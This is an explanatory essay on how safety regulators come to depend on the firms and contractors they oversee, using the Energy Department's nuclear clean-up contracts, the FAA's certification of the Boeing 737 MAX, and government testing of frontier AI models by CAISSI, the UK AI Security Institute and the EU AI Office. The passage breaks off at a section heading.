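# Regulators that depend on private laboratories and contractors for safety-critical work

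## What it means for a regulator to depend on those it oversees

A public safety regulator often has to rely on the organisations it oversees. Suppose a transport agency has to certify a new train brake. The manufacturer owns the only rig that can test the brake at full load, employs most of the engineers who understand its control software, and keeps the records of every earlier trial. The agency can read the manufacturer's test report, ask questions and refuse to certify the brake, but it cannot easily find out for itself whether the brake works. Its certificate therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's tests, its engineers' knowledge and the information it hands over.

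Similar arrangements exist at nuclear sites and in aircraft certification, banking supervision, vaccine manufacture and pollution control. They have also emerged for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of private companies (the developers) build and governments try to test. Each field has an overseer, the public body that must ensure the work is safe, whether as regulator, owner or customer.

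### Three kinds of dependence

The brake agency depends on the manufacturer in three ways. Its dependence is *operational* because the manufacturer runs the tests. The term also covers other cases where a private party runs a hazard or the protection around it, such as guards, filters or a test rig. The dependence is *expert* to the extent that the agency's staff could not judge the brake without help, even if they had every document. It is *informational* because the manufacturer holds the evidence, and the agency sees only what the manufacturer must disclose by law or contract or chooses to share.

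Different kinds of dependence call for different remedies. Hiring good engineers reduces expert dependence, but engineers cannot assess a trial without seeing its results. A legal power to demand records addresses informational dependence, but the agency may have no staff who can interpret them. Neither remedy helps much if the company running a waste plant walks away and someone else has to keep the ventilation on.

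Regulators depend on those they oversee to very different degrees. The American car safety regulator is near the low end. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars with dummies inside into walls, after which government researchers analyse the data, publish them and prescribe national standards.

The US Department of Energy relies heavily on contractors to clean up former nuclear weapons sites. These contractors are private organisations that the department pays to do work for which it remains answerable. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2026 that the department's clean-up office spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracting and has a contractor workforce of more than 25,000. The department also expects certain contractors to oversee their own performance,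 report potential problems and correct them, through "contractor assurance systems". The same companies therefore manage the hazard and supply much of the evidence about it. The clean-up office estimates that the work could last until 2100.

### Regulator, owner and customer

An overseer's other interests partly determine how much harm its dependence does. A regulator sets and enforces rules for an activity. An owner holds the site and bears the consequences of what happens there. A customer pays for the output and wants it on time.

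The Department of Energy is owner, regulator and customer at its nuclear sites. It owns or leases the facilities, and contractors operate many of them under its oversight, according to the department's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). It also regulates the nuclear safety of its major facilities under its own statutory authority, according to *Nuclear safety*, a clause in the US government's acquisition rules. And it pays the contractors. If the department stops an unsafe process as regulator, it bears the cost of the delay as customer and still has the waste as owner.

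An AI developer has a different relationship with the state. It owns its models, earns its money in the market and often gives government testers access voluntarily. The American testing body is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small unit of the Commerce Department called CAISI until autumn 2026. The British one is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers but appears to have more influence across its government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator in the ordinary sense because it supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

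In May 2026 the American centre, then still CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that its staff can examine capabilities relevant to national security. Only the developer can supply such a version of an unreleased model. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reported that all five companies could withdraw at any time and that the centre had no power to block a release.

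Because of this difference, remedies that work through a contract may not carry over from nuclear sites to AI. A department that pays a contractor can write access to records into the contract, withhold part of the fee, or replace the company and keep the site. CAISSI can do none of this to a developer. The customer's conflict of interest may also be milder in AI, because a testing centre has no production schedule of its own to protect. Some conflict remains, because governments use AI too. The Next Web reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company.

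Lessons about missing expertise and missing evidence should transfer better to other settings, because they do not depend on who pays. If anything, a regulator's lack of information is harder to overcome where the private party can end the visit.

### Hidden action and hidden information

Economists treat relations like these as cases of the principal-agent problem, in which one party, the agent, chooses an action that affects both itself and a less informed party, the principal. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two versions. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot observe what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, because chance also affects the result. A contractor may skip inspections for years without an accident, while a careful one has a fire. With *hidden information*, the principal may see the action but lacks some fact that the agent knows,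 and so cannot judge whether the action was the right one. For example, an overseer can watch a developer release a model without knowing what the developer's internal tests found. Arrow also applied the idea outside contracts, treating society as a principal and the polluter, whose conduct nobody can fully monitor, as its agent.

The standard answer is to design the payment so that the agent gains by acting well. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how far this goes, in a model that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) sets out. In simplified form, a firm's cost is

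c = β − e

where β stands for how costly the job is for that firm and e for the manager's effort to save money. The regulator observes c but neither β nor e, so a low bill may reflect hard work or an easy job. What the regulator can choose is b, the share of any cost overrun that public funds will cover. At b = 1, a cost-plus contract, the manager has no reason to save. At b = 0, a fixed price, the firm keeps whatever it saves and the manager works hard at saving, but a firm with an easy job also collects a large surplus at public expense. For all but the most efficient firms, the best contract lies somewhere between.

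In this model, safety is a form of quality that the regulator cannot verify, so a fixed price rewards the firm for cutting quality along with waste. Laffont and Tirole showed that when buyers cannot observe quality before they purchase, a strong concern for quality favours contracts closer to cost-plus, which weaken cost control. Safeguards are a harder case because a weak one may go unnoticed for decades after the regulator has paid for it. A generous contract can reduce the firm's incentive to skimp, but the regulator still does not learn whether the safeguard works.

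The remedy also requires someone to pay for it. The Academy distinguishes procurement, where the government receives the good, from regulation, where consumers do. The distinction doesn't change the mathematics, but it matters a great deal in practice because regulators rarely have the legal power to tax or subsidise a firm that sells directly to consumers. An overseer of AI developers is in roughly this position, so it has to address the information gap directly.

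### Why dependence is not the same as capture

Critics often blame a regulator's failures on *regulatory capture*. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve the term for regulation that consistently or repeatedly turns from the public interest towards the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They say anyone alleging capture should give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate effort plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They call capture weak if the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it wholesale.

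Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture rules out much familiar evidence. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission in place because it would lean more toward the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss argue that it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

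Dependence does not require such intent. Even if the brake manufacturer lobbies nobody and answers every question honestly, the agency will still know mainly what the manufacturer knows about the brake. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model of this effect, in which an agency can learn about its field only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. In the model, the more complex the field, the further outcomes drift towards what the firm prefers. A tougher agency does not avoid the problem. When its preferences diverge from the firm's, the firm invests less in self-regulation because it fears the agency will exploit the effort for its own ends, and the agency then has less to learn from. The model does not measure how strong the drift is in any real agency.

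*The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, an article written for a symposium on the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion, proposes that observers should presume capture, without requiring proof of intent, whenever an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies put forward. It argues that such a record signals a failure to take a precautionary approach to protecting the public. The article adds that companies can defeat the public-spirited motives of regulators by dominating the information presented to them. On that account, depending on companies for information can be one route to capture.

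The narrower definition is more useful for choosing remedies. Limits on lobbying, or on officials taking jobs in the industry, address deliberate influence but do not give the agency its own test equipment. Still, the two problems reinforce each other, because a company that wants to steer its regulator can do so much more easily if it also controls the evidence.

### The case for using private expertise

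Regulators have good reasons to accept some dependence. The people who built a brake understand it best, and a second, publicly owned test rig would be expensive and sit idle between certifications. It also saves time to give checks to those who already have the staff and equipment. These are the usual arguments for delegation, which is a regulator's formal transfer of checking or approval tasks to a private party, often the regulated firm itself.

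Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that companies produce useful information when they try to influence policy, and that they bear the cost because they hope to benefit. A regulator that shuts them out may come closer to the public's preferences but know less about the matter it is deciding. By contrast, Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, recalls that associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader regarded the US Food and Drug Administration as a puppet of industry, and criticised its presumption that almost all manufacturers could be trusted to put the public interest before profit.

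That presumption has some basis. Arrow noted that professional ethics and reputation enforce much responsible conduct that no payment scheme accounts for. Most delegated work also passes without an accident, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Serious accidents are rare under almost any arrangement, so a decade without one could reflect either good safeguards or luck.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies took a larger part where the potential harm to outsiders was great, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. For the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, public bodies judge the evidence, though the plants' own staff help to collect it. For radio-frequency devices, which are numerous, varied and relatively harmless, private auditors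 both collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. The study recorded who does the work and did not measure whether the regimes prevent harm, but it suggests that delegation is easiest to defend where the risks are well understood and there is a standard test.

Frontier AI fits that description poorly, but the argument from scarce skills is strong there. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for private auditors partly so that society need not rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. They are equally unwilling to let developers check their own work. Their proposal depends on the fact that an overseer can use private expertise without using that of the firm it oversees, provided that someone else has the skills and can get access to the evidence. The brake example hides this possibility because one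 company holds both the skills and the evidence. They write that AI developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

### How one kind of dependence leads to another

An agency may sensibly save money by leaving tests to a manufacturer, but its dependence can then grow. Once its staff stop running tests, they may in time lose the skill to judge anyone else's, and the agency then relies more on the manufacturer's reports. When a fault gets through, the agency can point to the manufacturer's test and the manufacturer to the agency's certificate, which makes it unclear who is responsible. If nobody else can do the work, the agency may tolerate a lapse it knows about, because stopping the manufacturer would stop the service. If the manufacturer also decides what outsiders may see, an audit can establish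 only what that access allows, which leaves the agency with weak grounds for ordering a halt.

These steps do not always follow from one another. An agency may keep its own test rig, or a law may require that records be opened. Frontier AI also starts at a different step, with a shortage of public expertise and evidence, because private companies built these systems from the start and governments had no comparable operation to hand over.

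## How handing over the work erodes the expertise to check it

When a regulator delegates a test, it also stops training people to run it. An engineer who has tested fifty brakes knows what a suspicious result looks like, while a colleague who has only read reports may have to ask the manufacturer whether an odd reading matters. Experienced staff retire or leave for the companies that now do the testing. The agency then needs the manufacturer's help to interpret the manufacturer's own results. When the next product arrives, few people at the agency can run the tests, so it delegates more of them.

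Officials may act sensibly at each step of this loop, because delegating any single task doesn't make an agency incompetent. The damage shows when they choose what to delegate. An agency should keep the new and dangerous items and pass on the routine ones, but its staff can only sort them if they understand the product well enough to notice what is new. Without that understanding, they may delegate the item that most needed the agency's independent judgement.

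Agencies also run short of experts for reasons unrelated to delegation, such as budget cuts or better pay elsewhere, and then delegate because of the shortage. This makes it hard to prove that delegation erodes expertise, since in an agency with few engineers and many delegated tasks, the shortage could be either the cause or the result of the delegation.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

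Several investigations have examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months and killed 346 people. The law allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to a qualified private person. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme gives these powers to companies. At Boeing, an authorised unit of the company's own engineers decides on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a Boeing design comply with FAA rules.

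The FAA keeps other decisions for itself. During the MAX project, one FAA office made those decisions and also supervised Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up after the second crash, examined that office in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It found that the office had delegated a high percentage of approvals and compliance findings to Boeing, and that some of the office's engineers had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel concluded that staff shortages "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists working on the project.

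The panel wanted the office to have enough experienced engineers that a shortage would never limit its decisions about which work to keep. That recommendation addresses the last step of the loop, in which an agency gives away work it would rather keep because it has nobody left to do it. The panel did not say that this had happened with any particular system on the MAX.

It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who were acting for the FAA, and recommended that the FAA make sure these engineers could speak openly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. Such pressure does more harm when the regulator is short of expertise. An FAA engineer who doesn't know the system well enough to recognize a weak approval has to trust the signature, and the person who signed may have been under pressure from a manager.

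### How the FAA lost sight of MCAS

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and received it in March 2017. A company that alters an approved design must show that the changed parts, and the areas they affect, comply with the applicable rules, but it need not have the rest of the aircraft reassessed. The panel found that the FAA had followed this procedure and that the procedure worked for self-contained changes. However, it did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted in the aircraft.

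One of the changes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the flight control computer that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed it for high-speed turns that the pilot steadily tightens, and later modified it to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the panel, wrote in his covering letter that MCAS had evolved from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one.

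The panel found that the certification documents did not reflect the changes to MCAS and that the safety and hazard assessments were not consistently up to date. The documents sent to the FAA also contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function, and they were so extensive and fragmented that it was difficult to assess whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. To piece together the information about MCAS, a reader would already have needed to know that it mattered.

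Another FAA group, which evaluated pilot training, had even less information. During certification, information about MCAS disappeared from the draft operating manual for flight crews, so the group was not fully aware of the software and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it. Boeing had also put most operating procedures in this manual, as FAA guidance allowed, where it could change them without FAA approval.

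The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the software were adequate. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, the Lion Air crash in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The FAA issued an emergency directive on cockpit procedures nine days later, but the aircraft kept flying until after the Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March.

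Missing information was part of the problem, along with missing expertise. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported the panel's findings that Boeing had withheld key information and that the FAA had lacked the expertise to understand the automated system, MCAS. The two failures are related, because an engineer who understood what MCAS was for would have had reason to ask what else it now did, and at what speeds.

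The clearest gap in expertise was in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The panel found that the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in the field. Boeing's hazard assessment assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately act to reduce them, for instance by re-trimming the aircraft. The crews of the two flights did not respond that way. Boeing had taken this assumption from the FAA's own guidance, and the FAA had few people who might have noticed that it did not fit the new system.

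The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had both followed the established certification process. That process still led to what the inspector general called "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, partly because FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models.

### The defence of delegation, and the reforms after the crashes

The international panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate work because it gives them access to expertise they would otherwise lack. It believed that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided that the regulator stays engaged and supervises the work adequately.

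Aviation's safety record supports this defence. Hart wrote that American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years, and that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Luck cannot easily explain safety over millions of flights. But most of those flights used designs that engineers already understood. The record can therefore show that delegation works on the whole without showing that it works for new software that links several systems.

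Hart also asked in the letter whether the FAA could make the delegation process less cumbersome and bureaucratic, since the procedures might be stifling the communication that safety requires. Engineers on both sides may know less about each other's work if they must go through formal channels. Stricter supervision could therefore widen the information gap it is meant to close if it adds another layer of approval.

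The panel held that delegation is safe if supervision is adequate, and the disagreement is over what adequate supervision requires. Supervision needs people who know the work, and defenders of delegation can argue that the agency only needs the budget to hire enough of them. But if handing over the work erodes the expertise to check it, hiring may not be enough, because new recruits also need somewhere to practise. The evidence from the 737 MAX fits both views, since the panel examined the office's condition during one project and did not trace how its skills had changed over the years.

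Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020, after the House transportation committee had conducted its own investigation. The chair of the aviation subcommittee said the investigation had found the FAA's certification process "deeply flawed" (House Transportation Committee Democrats, 2021). The full committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, promised to push the FAA to implement the act without delay.

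Changing the law was quicker than rebuilding the expertise. In February 2021, almost two years after the second crash, Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources and had not established thorough oversight of Boeing's delegated employees. The inspector general credited the FAA with starting to focus its oversight on the greatest risks and with addressing the pressure on Boeing's engineers, but *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* judged it unclear whether the agency's oversight could effectively identify future high-risk concerns in Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but an agency needs experienced engineers to take work back from a company, and a law cannot produce them in a few months.

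### Fewer reviews at the Energy Department

The US Department of Energy began a new round of delegation in March 2025, when the Energy Secretary ordered it to streamline the management of large construction projects at its national laboratories. The change is recent enough for outsiders to follow from the start, and GAO's *Efforts to Streamline Project Management at National Laboratories and Nuclear Sites* (2026) examines its likely effects.

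Under the department's existing rules, a project expected to cost more than $50 million passes through a series of "critical decisions", at which an official decides whether it may move to the next stage, such as from design to construction. More expensive projects need approval from more senior officials. The Secretary wanted to raise the threshold for delegating this authority from $50 million to $300 million. The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten national laboratories, has since given the authority for 20 projects to laboratory directors, who work for the contractors that run the laboratories.

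The Secretary also wanted fewer independent reviews, in which outside experts check a project's design, cost and schedule. GAO counted 41 active projects costing up to $300 million, for which most of these reviews could become optional. Another 25 projects, costing between $300 million and $1 billion, could have reviews only at specific critical decisions. That would end the required peer reviews between those decisions, now held at least once a year during construction. Eight of these projects already have approval to start building, on schedules of about five to almost twelve years, so each could go a long time without a review.

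Most of these reviews protect the department's budget rather than the public. But current rules also require a technical review of whether designers have properly built safety into a nuclear facility, and that review too could become optional for facilities costing up to $300 million.

GAO warned that staff would develop less expertise if the department held fewer peer reviews. Under the department's rules, review teams should bring together its most talented federal and contractor personnel so that they learn from one another. If the reviews stop, the department loses both a check on the project and part of its training for future reviewers. GAO has described the effect on expertise as possible, since too little time has passed for anyone to observe it.

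Some evidence suggests that the reviews are worth having. In 2008 GAO credited frequent peer reviews with helping the Office of Science to catch problems before they affected cost and schedule, and the following year it removed the office from its list of high-risk programmes. By contrast, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, learned late about large cost increases and delays in its Uranium Processing Facility project, partly because of poor contractor oversight and unreliable performance data, according to its own analysis. Neither case isolates the effect of reviews from other differences between the projects.

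The officials who favour the change have reasonable arguments. Office of Science officials told GAO that a second approval adds little because laboratory directors already review and approve the documents that would go to federal officials. They would rather spend reviewers' time on risky or failing projects than on successful ones. NNSA officials added that badly coordinated reviews can cause significant delays.

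The Office of Science kept control of eight projects that fell below the cost threshold, for reasons that included nuclear hazards, technical complexity and staff shortages at the laboratory concerned. Agencies ought to delegate selectively like this, but to do so they need experts of their own who can recognise which projects are too complex to hand over.

NNSA has refused to hand over any of its 13 smaller projects. Its lawyers advised that approving a critical decision is inherently governmental, so only federal employees may do it. Two parts of the same department have therefore set different limits on delegation. As of March 2026, the department had paused the formal revision of its rules, and officials could not say when they would finish it or what the final thresholds would be.

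GAO's main complaint was that the department had set no goals by which to judge the policy. The department agreed to fix this by September 2027. It plans to compare streamlined projects with conventional ones of similar scope and complexity, using the cost, schedule and technical data it already collects. The comparison may make the policy look better than it is, because the Office of Science delegated the projects it trusted and kept some with known problems. It also does not measure what federal staff know. If the policy eroded their expertise, projects could stay on schedule for years before these data showed the loss.

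The department is also losing reviewers for other reasons. In a separate inquiry into clean-energy demonstration projects, GAO found that the department's Office of Project Management, which had agreed to carry out independent assessments for those projects, lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025. That was the first year of the new policy, too early for delegation to explain the losses. But they leave the department with fewer people able to take work back if a contractor's project goes wrong.

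### AI testing with a small public staff

Public bodies that test AI models started with little expertise to lose, so they must build it and then keep it. The American centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). Britain has far fewer frontier developers than the United States.

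CAISSI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has also served as acting director since then. Other staff have left too. In a unit this small, each departure can take away much of what it knows about a developer's models. Some of that knowledge may come from tests that nobody outside can repeat.

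The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Publishing a testing body's methods lets outside researchers find mistakes in them and other governments build on them. It also helps scientists build a reputation, which gives them a reason to work for an employer that cannot match developers' salaries. The halt need not affect the tests themselves, and CAISSI's staff may still be learning from every model they examine. For now, though, developers may see more of the centre's work than independent experts do, even though the centre is supposed to check on those developers.

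OpenAI, whose models CAISSI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is evidence against the simple view that industry keeps its overseer weak. A developer can have good reasons to want a competent government tester, including the credibility that its tests give the developer's products.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the closer connection could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. More money would help the centre hire experts, but they may not stay if they doubt that anyone will hear their findings.

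### Evaluations that the EU AI Office buys

The European Union's AI Office has chosen to buy much of its technical capacity. A European Commission tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, invited contractors to help the office monitor developers' compliance with the AI Act. The act allows the office to evaluate general-purpose models, and allows the Commission to request changes to a model or restrict its availability. The Commission keeps these powers, but contractors supply much of the technical work on which it may have to base such a decision.

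Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the tender's value as €9.08 million, in six lots. A forum post encouraging AI safety groups to bid, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, listed the value of each lot. The largest, at €2 million, covered the use of AI in cyberattacks. The lots on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on loss of control over AI systems were worth €1.8 million each. Those on harmful manipulation and on wider social risks such as discrimination were worth €1.2 million each, and the lot for software to test AI agents was worth €1.08 million.

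The Commission wanted broadly the same services for the five lots on specific risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to model how harm could occur and to set thresholds for it. They build new evaluations that remain private to the Commission and adapt existing public ones. They also write the procedure and reporting template for risk assessments, run complex tests on request, and regularly brief the office on new models and incidents.

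The threshold determines which test results count as dangerous, and the reporting template determines what an official reading those results will see. AI Office staff may learn enough to challenge both if they take an active part in the workshops. If they mostly approve what the contractors bring, the office will have tests whose assumptions it cannot defend when a developer disputes a finding.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists two partners, SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The work runs for three years. If the contract matches the value in the tender, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year, which will not pay for many specialists at each. FAR.AI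 is also a subcontractor for the lot on harmful manipulation.

The work on wider social risks went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy whose collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Its project runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which helps implement the AI Act. A firm that has worked on the code knows the material well, but may be slower than a newcomer to notice gaps in the code.

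Boeing's engineers checked Boeing's aircraft for the FAA, whereas the AI Office has hired organisations that do not build the frontier models they assess. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the AI Office still depends on outside expertise. The Commission has some protection because it required the new evaluation tools to be private to it, so it does not have to buy the same test again from the same supplier. Someone on its staff will still have to know how to run the tools and update them as models change.

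The office already has some expertise. Its staff contributed, in a personal capacity, to a 2026 *Science* paper on AI evaluations that the European Commission describes as a significant contribution to the field. Supervising a contract takes different skills from publishing research, but people who can do the research are better placed to recognise a poor evaluation from a contractor.

Governments can also come to depend on the same supplier. SecureBio (2026) describes the European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American centre. It plans to fit established tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework. Sharing a specialist saves money and makes results easier to compare. But if one of the specialist's tests fails to detect a dangerous capability, American and European officials could both miss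 it, and each might take the other's result as confirmation.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), despite its larger budget, also buys evaluation work. One of its procurement notices is for an *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it awarded a contract for cyber evaluations and advice without competition, saying that only one firm could supply the services. An overseer in that position has little more choice than the FAA has when it needs someone who knows how Boeing's software works.

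## Oversight based on the contractor's own reports

When US Department of Energy offices are short of safety staff, they rely more on contractor assurance systems, through which the contractors oversee themselves. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is an independent agency that advises the department on safety at defence nuclear sites. Its *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022) reports that all the staffing plans the board's staff examined included greater reliance on these systems as one of their stopgaps.

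### What a contractor assurance system contains

The Department of Energy (2011) set out the requirements in a standing order on oversight. Each system must have at least six elements:

1. A method for checking that the system itself works. Outside audits and peer reviews may supplement the contractor's internal checks but may not replace them.
2. Rigorous and credible self-assessments, which must cover the activities with the worst potential consequences.
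3. A structured process for managing "issues", the department's word for deficiencies in a programme or in performance. The contractor ranks them by significance. For the more significant ones it must analyse the causes, correct them and later verify that the correction prevented a recurrence.
4. Timely communication with the department's contracting officer, including electronic access to the system's information.
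5. Continuous improvement, drawing on channels such as telephone hotlines and suggestion forms for employees.
6. Metrics and targets for judging performance, including comparisons with other contractors, industry and research institutions.

Suppose a technician notices that a radiation monitor has missed its calibration. She enters the problem in the system, and a manager gives it a significance level, which determines how thoroughly the contractor must investigate. Someone has the monitor calibrated and closes the issue, and the closure goes into the figures that federal officials read. The contractor's employees decide what the record contains, because they enter, rank and close each issue.

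### How the reports steer federal inspections

The order directs federal officials to tailor their own oversight to the effectiveness of the contractor's system, the hazards at the site and the risk. They may change how often or how rigorously they check a particular area, so a contractor with a mature system and a good record can expect fewer or lighter checks. The department's guidance also calls for "baseline oversight", a minimum that officials carry out however well the contractor performs. But the board's staff found that, for some subjects, the department's directives require few checks more often than once every three years.

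An invented example shows what can go wrong. Two contractors run similar plants, and each plant has 40 deficiencies. Contractor A reports all 40, while Contractor B reports 10. The overseer has 50 inspections and shares them out in proportion to the reports:

inspections for A = 50 × 40 / (40 + 10) = 40

inspections for B = 50 × 10 / (40 + 10) = 10

The plants have the same number of deficiencies, but A gets four times as many inspections. If the inspectors at B check only what it reported, they will look at those 10 deficiencies and miss the other 30. A may also learn to report less, since reporting only 10 deficiencies next year would reduce its share to 25 inspections without making its plant any safer.

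The department's order contains no such formula, and officials consider hazards as well as reports. But any rule that sends inspectors mainly to places where problems have been reported will have this weakness to some degree.

Officials could instead take A's long list as proof that its system works, and inspect A less. That would reward candour, but it would also reward padding the list with trivia. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) describes a case at the Idaho National Laboratory, where the clean-up contractor documented 15 radiological events between June 2024 and February 2025. Most happened during routine work, and they included failures to wear dosimeters, which measure a person's radiation dose. An Idaho official said the assurance system might count as effective because it had exposed the trend, or as ineffective because the problem had recurred 15 times first.

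One of the department's local field offices, which oversaw the Pantex and Y-12 nuclear weapons plants, avoided some of this ambiguity. At Y-12, contractors had assessed their own security favourably before intruders broke in in 2012. The office rated the contractor's assurance system as a separate subject, on a scale from 1 to 30, with 30 being the worst. It then applied that score to every other subject to decide how much extra federal oversight each needed. Under this method, a contractor whose reports officials distrusted got more inspections, whereas B got fewer. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reviewed the office, the contractor's system had a score of 28. The board's staff questioned whether the office had enough people for the extra oversight that score implied.

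### Ratings without criteria

The other field offices in the board's review had less defined methods. The staff concluded that the department relied on contractors' assurance systems without sufficient documented evidence that the systems were reliable and effective. The staff studied how federal officials evaluated the systems, not the systems themselves, so the finding is not a judgment of the contractors' honesty.

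The Department of Energy replied in its *Report on DOE's, Including NNSA's, Evaluation of Federal Safety Oversight Processes* (2023) that its existing oversight was adequate, but it agreed to develop new criteria for judging assurance systems, possibly with numerical thresholds. It planned to start from tools produced by the Energy Facility Contractors Group, a contractor-led association. In January 2026, headquarters officials in the department's clean-up office told GAO that they knew of no concrete steps to develop such criteria.

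GAO's audit, published in August 2026, covers three clean-up contracts. They were worth about $10 billion at the Hanford site, $6.4 billion at Idaho and $2.1 billion at Los Alamos. GAO chose them partly for their value and purpose, so they are not a representative sample of the department's sites.

At Hanford and Idaho, the field offices and the contractors declared the assurance systems generally effective for 2021 and 2022, the most recent years available. None of them defined "effective" or stated their criteria, and GAO could not determine how they reached their conclusions. The Los Alamos field office had hired an outside reviewer and did not declare the system effective. It listed concerns instead, including that the contractor lacked effective processes for finding its own significant issues.

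The two favourable declarations also recorded problems that were hard to reconcile with the rating. Hanford officials described work planning so poor that the department had formally requested a corrective action plan. Idaho officials cited the number and severity of abnormal events, including a serious violation of the rules that protect workers from hazardous energy sources such as live electrical circuits.

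Later evidence from Hanford was worse. In January 2024 the contractor reviewed a sample of 33 issues at the two highest levels of significance, from January 2022 to October 2023, and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them, or nearly 40 percent. The sample is small, so even if the contractor chose it at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 56 percent.

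The review also came after the period covered by the "effective" rating, so officials could not have used it for that rating. The contractor found the problem itself. The first required element of an assurance system is a way to check that the system works, and Hanford's contractor had one in this instance.

Federal officials and contractors seem to disagree about how well the systems perform. In March 2026 the Energy Facility Contractors Group surveyed both. Of the contractors' staff who answered, 62 percent considered their systems "effective", while 67 percent of the department's respondents chose "somewhat effective". Contractors gave the higher ratings, as one would expect, but only 37 contractor staff and 24 officials replied, response rates of 25 and 41 percent. The officials were also contacts of the group's member companies, so they may not be typical of the department. Of the officials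 who replied, 39 percent wanted clearer expectations, such as criteria for a well-performing system.

### What happens to the issues that contractors record

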